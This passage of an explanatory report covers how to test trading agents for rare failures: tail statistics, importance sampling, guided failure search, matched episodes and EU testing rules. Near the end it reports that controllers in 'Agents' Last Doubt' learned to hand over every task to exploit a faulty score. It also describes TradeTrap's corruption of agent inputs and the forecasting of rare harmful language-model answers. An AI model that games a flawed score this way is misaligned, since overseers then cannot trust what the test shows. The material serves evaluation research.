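In *Losing money with a high Sharpe ratio*, Vovk (2011) examined how high the Sharpe ratio can be for an account that has lost money. If an account gains 5% in each of 999 periods and then loses everything, its ratio is about 1.5 per period. More winning periods before the loss can make the ratio arbitrarily high. But Vovk also showed that this requires a nearly total loss in one period. If no period loses more than 30%, a losing account can't have a ratio above about 0.30, and if no period loses more than 50%, the limit is 0.42.

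Vovk considers the limit of 0.30 reassuring, since a good Sharpe ratio is conventionally above 1. It is less reassuring for monthly data, because analysts usually annualize a monthly ratio by multiplying it by √12, which turns 0.30 into 1.04. However, reaching that limit takes monthly gains of 950%. If gains are also capped at 30%, the limit is 0.15 per month, or about 0.53 per year. So a high Sharpe ratio is fairly good evidence that the account made money overall if the record includes a crash, but the more common danger is that the record ends before the crash.

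Ingersoll, Welch and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that such gaming works on popular measures even when trading is expensive. They describe a measure that resists it and resembles the average of a *power utility* function over the record. Power utility gives each further dollar less value the richer the account already is, so a large loss counts for more than its size. With a risk aversion of 3, for instance, a return *r* has the value

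−1 / (2(1 + r)²).

The tester averages these values and finds the fixed return whose value equals that average. In the illustration, that return is −1.5% for always trading, 0.3% for the imperfect gate and 1.9% for the perfect gate. Never trading gives zero, so this figure ranks the four policies sensibly, unlike the worst-5% average. The tester has to choose the risk aversion. A value of 1 gives the compounded growth rate from earlier, and higher values penalise crashes more. A crash missing from the record still can't lower the result.

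### How many episodes until a failure appears

If each episode independently has probability *p* of being bad, a test of *n* episodes contains no bad ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, a test of five episodes has a 77% chance of containing no bad ones. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 59 episodes.

The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from a clean test. Suppose *n* episodes contain no severe losses. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

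(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Episodes without a severe loss | Chance of this if 5% are bad | Highest plausible failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 36% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 3% |
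| 300 | under 0.001% | 1.0% | 1% |

The approximation is poor for five episodes, but the exact figure is still high. Two of the models in KellyBench each completed five runs without losing everything, which is compatible with a 45% chance of ruin per run. In the illustration, twenty episodes without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 13.9%, at which the agent loses an average of 3.1% per episode. To calculate that average, the tester would also have to know that the agent loses 35% when it fails, and a test without failures provides no information about this.

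Finding a failure is much easier than finding out whether the agent is profitable. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by √n. For the illustration's mean of 0.15% to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, the test needs

n = (1.96 × 8.06 / 0.15)² ≈ 11,100

episodes. Even then, the measured mean has only an even chance of crossing that threshold, and raising the chance to 80% takes about 22,700. If an episode lasts a month, 11,100 of them would take 925 years.

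A hundred episodes are too few to show whether the agent makes or loses money on average, even if they are perfectly representative. If exactly 5 of the 100 are bad, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, which corresponds to a mean return anywhere from a 1.4% gain to a 2.2% loss.

Comparing two policies can take far fewer episodes if both trade in the same ones. The imperfect gate and the agent that always trades score the same in 87.5% of episodes, so the random variation between episodes mostly cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. Their average difference is 0.86 points, with a standard deviation of 6.0. By the same formula, about 190 shared episodes are enough, or about 390 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that the average difference follows a bell curve, and the gate's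 benefit comes from only 3% of episodes.

### How uncertain a tail average is

A worst-5% average from 100 episodes uses only five scores. If the test of the agent that always trades includes only two bad episodes, those five scores are two losses of 35% and three gains of 2%, and the average is −12.8%. About 44% of 100-episode tests contain fewer than five bad episodes and make the tail look better than it is. No test can make it look worse, because the illustration has no loss above 35%. Over many tests, the estimate therefore averages −29%, which is more optimistic than the true value of −35%.

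Chan et al. and Agarwal et al. use the *bootstrap* to calculate confidence intervals. The tester draws a new set of scores from the recorded ones, with replacement, recalculates the summary figure, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. When exactly five of 100 test episodes are bad, the interval for the average of the worst 5% runs from −35% to about −5%.

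Bootstrap samples contain only scores that the test has already produced. If the test contained no crash, every resampled worst-5% average in the illustration is 2%, so the interval has zero width. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method relies on the recorded scores resembling the true distribution, and they found its intervals too narrow with only three runs.

A mathematical guarantee avoids this problem if the tester knows the range of possible scores in advance. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) restates a bound that Brown proved in 2007. Let all losses lie between *a* and *b*, and let *q* be the tail fraction. The true tail loss exceeds the estimate by more than

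(b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (qn))

with probability at most δ. Suppose a tester wants 95% confidence that the true worst-5% loss is no more than 5 points above the estimate. If scores can only lie between −35% and 2%, the bound requires about 22,400 episodes. If the account could lose everything, so that scores range from −100% to 2%, it requires about 170,000. The bound has to hold for every distribution in that range, so the real error is usually much smaller, but the tester can't know by how much without assuming something about the tail.

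An agent that borrows or sells short can lose more than its account, so its losses may have no fixed range to put into the formula. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for unlimited losses by assuming that very large ones are extremely rare. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) allows heavier tails, but it uses a truncated estimate and still assumes a limit on how heavy the tail can be. More episodes reduce the error in both cases, but they don't remove the need for these assumptions.

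### Extrapolating past the worst recorded loss

The generalised Pareto curve, which the hedging experiment in the previous section used for training, can also estimate losses larger than any in a test. Extreme-value theory justifies the curve for a wide class of distributions, provided that the threshold *u* is high. The probability that a loss above *u* exceeds it by more than *y* is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

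Here σ is again the curve's scale and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exponential, and the probability of a large loss falls quickly as its size grows. When ξ is positive, the probability falls more slowly. When ξ is negative, losses have a maximum size.

Take a different hypothetical agent, whose losses vary in size. In 1,000 test episodes, 50 lose more than 10%, and a fitted curve has σ = 5% and ξ = 0.2. The loss that the agent would exceed once in 1,000 episodes is

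u + (σ/ξ) × (50^ξ − 1) = 10% + 25% × 1.19 ≈ 40%,

where 50 is the ratio between the 5% of episodes above the threshold and the 0.1% of interest. The standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k for *k* losses above the threshold, or 0.17 here. If ξ is really 0, the answer is 30%, and if it is 0.4, the answer is 57%. So even with 1,000 episodes and the correct family of curves, one standard error in either direction changes the estimate from an unpleasant loss to more than half of the account. At one in 10,000 episodes, the range would be wider still.

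The extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces moderate and extreme losses. That may be reasonable for an agent that holds a steady position in a volatile share, but it is a bad assumption for one that sells insurance against crashes or buys more as the price falls. Such an agent's moderate losses come from ordinary fluctuations, while its extreme losses come from the failure of the strategy. Leverage also breaks the assumption, since liquidation can turn a moderate loss into a total one.

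A tester can check part of this by raising the threshold and refitting. If ξ changes a lot, the curve doesn't describe the tail well. A stable ξ mildly supports the fit over the recorded range, but it can't rule out a different kind of loss beyond that range.

### When 2,461 episodes are really 62

The calculations above all use independent episodes, and market history contains fewer of them than it seems to. Ten years of daily prices cover about 2,500 trading days. A tester who starts a 40-day episode on each possible day gets 2,461 episodes, but neighbouring ones share 39 of their 40 days. Only 62 episodes fit into the ten years without overlapping.

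If none of the 2,461 episodes contains a severe loss, the rule of three seems to limit the failure rate to 0.12%. With 62 episodes, the limit is 4.8%. Overlap can also make failures look too common, because one terrible day in the middle of the decade falls inside 40 different episodes and can appear in the results as 40 severe losses. The test of the options market maker in the previous section had the same weakness.

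Even episodes that don't overlap may be related, because a crisis can last for months and worsen the results of several in a row. Twenty shares over the same period provide less than twenty times the evidence of one share, because they tend to crash together.

To allow for dependence between nearby episodes, a tester can bootstrap with whole blocks of consecutive days, each longer than an episode and preferably longer than a crisis. This usually widens the confidence interval, but with only two crises in the data, no resampling method will reveal much about a third. A simulator can supply any number of independent episodes, but their failure rate applies to the simulated market and may differ from the rate in the real one.

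### The figures a report should give

A useful report on a trading agent would start with three counts: the episodes, the separate market periods behind them, and the training runs. It would describe the worst training run as well as the typical one. Then it would give:

- every episode's score, or a performance profile drawn over single episodes;
- the mean, with an interval that allows for overlapping episodes;
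- the number of episodes with a loss above a limit that the tester chose before the test, with the highest failure rate the test can't rule out;
- the average of the worst 5%, with the number of scores in it;
- the worst episode and the largest drawdown within any episode.

For 100 independent episodes of the illustration, with a loss limit of 20%, the main line of the report would read "5 severe losses in 100 episodes, plausible rate 1.6% to 11.3%, average severe loss 35%". Readers could then see that the agent is dangerous and that nobody yet knows whether it makes money. The report can still include the median of 2% to describe an ordinary episode.

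Finding failures through random testing is slow, so a tester may search for markets where the agent fails instead. The tester should report episodes from this search separately, because the share of failures among them doesn't estimate how often the agent will fail in use.

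## How can a test find the bad conditions and show whether timing is at fault?

If only 0.1% of episodes were bad, a tester would need about 3,000 random episodes to be 95% sure of seeing one, compared with 59 in the illustration. Searching for failures is quicker, but a tester who picks the markets has to correct for that choice before estimating how often the agent fails. The tester also needs a different kind of test to find out whether bad timing caused the losses.

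### Picking the markets

The simplest approach is to sort markets by condition and run many episodes of each kind. EvoPathBench's six market families allow this, and the hedging study similarly tested its agents on extreme price paths.

A tester could take rare conditions from history, replaying August 2007 for a market maker or the spring of 2009 for a momentum strategy. These scenarios are plausible because they happened, but there are few of them, and recorded prices don't respond to the agent's orders. A language model may also have learned the outcomes in training.

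A simulator can supply as many scenarios as the tester wants. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a model that generates order flow, and stress-tests an asset by adding buy or sell orders at ten times their real frequency. *TraderBench* (2026) alters cryptocurrency data in progressive stages of market manipulation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 academic trading systems and considers whether they foresee crashes, how they react to shocks, and how they contain losses and recover. Separating these abilities is useful because an agent that fails to foresee a crash may still limit its losses once the crash begins.

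Some stress tests attack the agent rather than the market. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) started trading agents from identical conditions and disturbed one component at a time, such as the market information or the record of holdings. Small disturbances led to runaway positions and large drawdowns. This is evidence that the agents are fragile, but an agent with excellent timing could also lose money if someone corrupts its data.

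### Importance sampling

Testing rare markets more often than they occur makes the raw failure rate too high. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by weighting each episode. Let *p(x)* be the probability of market *x* in normal use, and *q(x)* the probability that the tester picks it. Let *cᵢ* be 1 if the agent fails in episode *i* and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate over *n* episodes is

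(1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The imperfect gate in the illustration still trades in 40% of bad episodes. Bad markets make up 5% of normal use, but the tester makes them half of a 100-episode test, so each bad episode has a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If the agent loses 35% in 20 of the 50 bad episodes and has no severe losses in the good ones, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.1/100 = 2%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. A test that drew episodes at random from normal use would need about 1,200 of them to be as precise.

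That precision depends on knowing *p(x)*, which the tester can't learn by running the agent. If bad markets really make up 10% of normal use, the failure rate is 4%. The tester has to estimate their frequency from market history, which may contain only a few crises.

The estimate will also be too low if the tester never picks some market where the agent can fail. Picking such a market too rarely is nearly as bad, because most tests will miss it, and the occasional test that includes it will give it a huge weight and greatly overestimate the failure rate.

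*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that the most precise estimate of an agent's failure rate comes from picking markets in proportion to *p(x)* × √*f(x)*, where *p(x)* is how common market *x* is and *f(x)* is the agent's chance of failing in it. Suppose two markets are equally common, and the agent fails 4% of the time in one and 1% in the other. The tester should then run twice as many episodes in the riskier market. However, the tester doesn't know *f(x)* before testing.

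### Learning where an agent fails

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind estimated *f(x)* from the agent's own training history. Agents fail often early in training, and the researchers expected finished agents to fail less often but in related situations. They trained a neural network to predict failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. To find a failure, they drew many ordinary starting situations, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

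They tried this in two simulators. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over. The first two rows of the table are medians over five agents.

| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure by guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
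| To estimate it within a factor of three, by importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid agents had trained for about 300,000 episodes. A random test of the same length would still have about a 6.5% chance of finding no failure in the median agent.

For the humanoid, guided search found a failure about 3,000 times faster than random testing, but importance sampling estimated the failure rate only 34 times faster. A search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover all the ways the agent can fail.

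Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations in which an agent had failed during training. This usually found humanoid failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one agent that random testing showed could fail. An agent can learn to handle the situations it trained on and still fail in others. Likewise, a trading agent trained on 2008 may survive a replay of that year without having learned to handle other crises.

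Guided search has a similar weakness, because it assumes that early and finished agents fail in related ways. An early trading agent might lose money by trading too much, while the finished one loses money only by buying into a lasting repricing. A predictor trained on the early losses would then direct the search to the wrong markets. The 2018 experiments are strong evidence that random testing can miss failures, but they don't show that guided search would work for trading agents.

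### Forecasting from near misses

A language-model trader can behave differently each time it runs in the same market, so one safe run doesn't prove that it is safe there. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) accounted for this randomness by measuring the probability that a given query would produce a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then used the highest probabilities in a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set.

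They convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). In the extreme tail, the score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose a tester applies this to a trader and measures the chance that it buys despite clear evidence of a repricing. The highest chance, *p*, is 0.1% among 100 market states and 1% among 1,000, so −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If −ln *p* falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in states, the highest chance will be about 4.6% among 10,000 states and 13% among 100,000.

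When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse over 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In their main test of worst-case forecasts, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. These forecasts are useful early warnings, but an error of up to tenfold could be the difference between an acceptable trading risk and a disastrous one.

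The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift. A tester might therefore use their method to forecast a trader's rare mistakes in familiar markets, but couldn't rely on it when the regime changes.

### Possible failures and likely ones

A failure found by search matters more when markets like the one that caused it are common. Suppose an agent fails in 12 of 20 markets that a search selected. Similar markets would add only 0.006 percentage points to the overall failure rate if they made up one in 10,000 normal episodes, but 3 points if they made up one in 20.

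Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss others because it looks in the wrong places or stops too early, so a search that finds nothing does not prove the agent is safe.

A synthetic market may also be impossible rather than merely rare. Researchers often check simulators for *stylised facts*, statistical patterns that appear in many real markets. *Financial Market as a Self-Organized Ecosystem* (2026) uses four:

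- Extreme returns are more common than under a bell-shaped distribution.
- The tail exponent is about 3, which makes a move twice as large about eight times as rare.
- The sizes of price moves remain correlated over long periods.
- Trading volume tends to be higher when prices move more.

A simulator that fails these checks is suspect, but passing them is only weak evidence that it is suitable. A simulator in which every price fall eventually reversed could pass all four, yet it would contain no bad episodes for the agent in the illustration. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (2025) points out that no established quantitative test exists for the realism of arbitrary aspects of synthetic data.

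A simulator can test timing only if the warnings an agent sees are realistically related to what happens next. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly news affects simulated orders and comparing this with real markets, which would check part of that relation. A tester can also start with a real episode and change one thing at a time until the agent fails. A single change, such as a company losing its main customer, is easier to judge for plausibility than an entire invented market.

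### Matched episodes

To test whether timing caused a loss, the tester can run matched episodes that differ in whether the strategy's relation holds. In the illustration, the share could follow the same path from 100 to 88 dollars in four versions:

- **Reverting:** There is no news, and the price returns to 100.
- **Repricing with a warning:** Before the agent's first purchase, a report reveals that the company has lost its main customer. The price falls to 40.
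- **Repricing without a warning:** The price falls to 40, but nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the episode from an ordinary dip in time.
- **Irrelevant news:** A report appears that has no bearing on the company's value, and the price returns to 100.

An agent with good timing should buy in the reverting episodes and stand aside after the genuine warning. Irrelevant news shouldn't stop it from buying. It may lose heavily when there is no warning, but those losses are due to bad luck rather than bad timing.

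The tester should repeat this on many price paths and compare the agent with policies whose behaviour is known. One always uses the strategy, one never trades, and one has a perfect gate that uses information about the future. An *informed gate* is also a useful comparison. It uses only information the agent could observe and blocks trading after genuine warnings.

Suppose 4% of all episodes in the illustration are repricings with a warning and 1% are repricings without one. The agent under test stands aside in 20% of the episodes with a warning and 5% of those without one. The table leaves out irrelevant news.

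| Policy | Reverting | Repricing with warning | Repricing without warning | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy always on | 2% | −35% | −35% | 0.15% |
| Agent under test | 1.9% | −28% | −33.25% | 0.35% |
| Informed gate | 2% | 0% | −35% | 1.55% |
| Perfect gate | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Stand aside | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect gate earns 1.9%, so the strategy is profitable when used at the right times. The agent earns 1.55 percentage points less. Of that gap, 0.35 points is the difference between the perfect gate and the informed one. This part is due to chance, because nobody could have avoided those losses without foresight. The other 1.20 points are due to poor timing, mostly buying after warnings.

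The agent has learned something about timing, since it earns 0.20 points more than the always-on strategy. But the informed gate earns 1.40 points more than that strategy, so the agent gets only about a seventh of the available benefit.

If higher trading costs turned the 2% gain in reverting episodes into a 0.5% loss, the strategy itself would be poor. It would lose money in every version, and the best gate would never open.

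This diagnosis can take far fewer episodes than a test of profit. If an agent stands aside in 5% of 100 reverting episodes and 20% of 100 warned ones, all on independent price paths, the difference is about 3.3 standard errors. That is good evidence that the agent responds to the warning. Showing that the always-on strategy has a positive average profit takes about 11,100 random episodes.

The hardest part is deciding what the agent could have known. In a simulator, the tester writes the warnings and controls when they appear. But in historical data, hindsight can make an ambiguous report look like an obvious warning, so the tester should define the informed gate before looking at the outcomes.

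### Removing the learned rule

The tester can also remove the rule meant to act as a gate and rerun the matched episodes. In a skill document, for example, the tester could shorten "buy falls only when no news explains them" to "buy falls" and leave the rest unchanged.

If the agent now buys more often after warnings but trades as before in reverting episodes, the condition was controlling when it used the strategy. If its orders don't change, the condition had no effect. If it trades more in every version, the condition had probably made it more cautious without improving its timing. EvoPathBench removed the entire document, which measures whether the notes help but can't separate the effect of a strategy from the effect of its conditions.

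Removing text can have unintended effects, and a language model's orders vary between runs anyway. The tester should therefore also run the original document again, along with a version that has an irrelevant sentence in place of the condition. For a neural network with no written rules, the tester can replace each news report with one from another episode. If the orders don't change, the network probably wasn't using the news.

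### Plotting loss against coverage

The tester can distinguish good timing from trading less by plotting losses against *coverage*, the share of episodes in which the agent trades. The agent outputs its confidence before each episode, and the tester calculates what the agent would have lost by trading only in the 95% of episodes where it was most confident, then the top half, and so on.

The table does this for the always-trading agent in the illustration. It shows the loss from bad episodes, averaged over all episodes, including skipped ones. In the middle column, confidence is lowest after a genuine warning and otherwise random.

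| Coverage | Random confidence | Confidence that reflects warnings | Perfect confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| 95% | 1.66% | 0.35% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.88% | 0.18% | 0% |

If the agent's confidence is random, trading half as often halves the loss, so the curve is a straight line. An agent shows evidence of timing only if its curve lies below that line. If the agent varies its position size, the tester should measure coverage by money at risk, because otherwise halving every position would look like better timing.

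The tester also needs to plot the average score, since never trading always gives the smallest loss. In the middle column, skipping only the warned episodes raises the average score from 0.15% to 1.55%. Reducing coverage further, to 50%, lowers it to 0.81%, because most of the additional skipped episodes would have been profitable.

### Agents' Last Doubt

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, used matched runs to train language-model agents on when to act. The agents completed tasks with software tools in a simulator and didn't trade. They could ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one.

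A normal record shows only what happened after the action the agent chose. Liu and colleagues therefore copied the simulator's state at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted action, and let the agent finish the task from there. They scored the 3,115 outcomes for success, cost and unauthorised irreversible actions, then used them to train a *controller*, a separate model that can override the agent's choice.

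When the controller stayed in charge throughout each task, it intervened in 93% of decisions and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that returned control to the agent once the controller had proposed the same kind of action three times in a row. The intervention rate fell to 23%, and the score was 0.034 above the original agent's.

They also varied the number of repetitions needed before the controller stepped back, which gives something close to a coverage curve. On unfamiliar tasks, raising this number from two to five increased the intervention rate from 10% to 42%, and the score fell from 0.036 above the original agent's to 0.007 below it. So intervening less often helped, but this doesn't show that the controller had learned when to intervene.

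A fixed schedule that intervened about as often is a better test. The controller beat it by 0.020, but the confidence interval ran from −0.004 to 0.044, so the advantage may be due to chance. The controller also caused more critical errors than the original agent, so its higher score doesn't mean it was safer.

Matched tasks showed that a controller failed to recognise conditions. In each of 24 pairs, the controller lacked a fact that was available in the software in one version and known only to the user in the other. It should have looked the fact up in the first version and asked the user in the second. It preferred looking it up in both, so it got none of the pairs right.

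Liu and colleagues also show mathematically that part of their training method can favour the action that wins more often over the one with the better average result. In the illustration, this part of the method could favour buying at every price fall, even if bad episodes became common enough to make that unprofitable.

A further test used a benchmark of retail and airline tasks. The trained controllers chose to hand the task over at all 6,771 decisions. Liu and colleagues traced this apparent failure to how they had scored the training runs. They had cut off each run after a fixed number of turns, and the benchmark gave zero to any run that did not end naturally. Handing over ended the run immediately, so it was the only action that could score above zero. The controllers had learned the right response to faulty scores, so the test couldn't show whether they could have learned anything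 better.

A trading test can have the same flaw. If prices take three months to recover, but each episode ends after one month and counts any unrealised loss, even a good mean-reversion strategy will appear to lose money, and training will teach the agent to stand aside. The tester can check for this by running the always-on strategy in episodes where prices are known to revert. If it doesn't beat standing aside, the tester should try longer episodes before blaming the agent or the strategy.

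### What EU rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to test each year whether their systems and controls can withstand increased order flows or market stresses. As part of this test, firms must show that their systems can process twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

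Under Article 5, in the FCA Handbook's *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), firms must also have testing methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm. The regulation's text, which opens with *General Organisational Requirements*, requires these methods to ensure that the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended manner or contribute to disorderly trading. The algorithm must also continue "to work effectively in stressed market conditions", and the firm must be able to switch it off when necessary. Firms must adapt their tests to the markets where they will use the algorithm.

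The agent in the illustration could easily pass a capacity test, because it places only fifteen small orders as the price falls. It also follows its buying rule exactly. The requirement to work effectively under stress comes closest to covering its failure, and a regulator could reasonably argue that an algorithm that loses 35% isn't working effectively.

But a particular strategy can stop working even when the market as a whole isn't stressed. The company in the illustration could lose its main customer while the rest of the market is calm. A firm could test its agent in a market-wide crash and never test it on such a repricing. These provisions don't explicitly require firms to identify the conditions their strategies depend on, or to test what happens when those conditions disappear.

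The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), has since issued guidance on supervising algorithmic trading, which covers testing and touches on AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), the guidance on pre-trade controls concerns erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could disrupt the market. An agent that keeps buying a falling share may involve neither, since each order can be valid and the software can work as designed.
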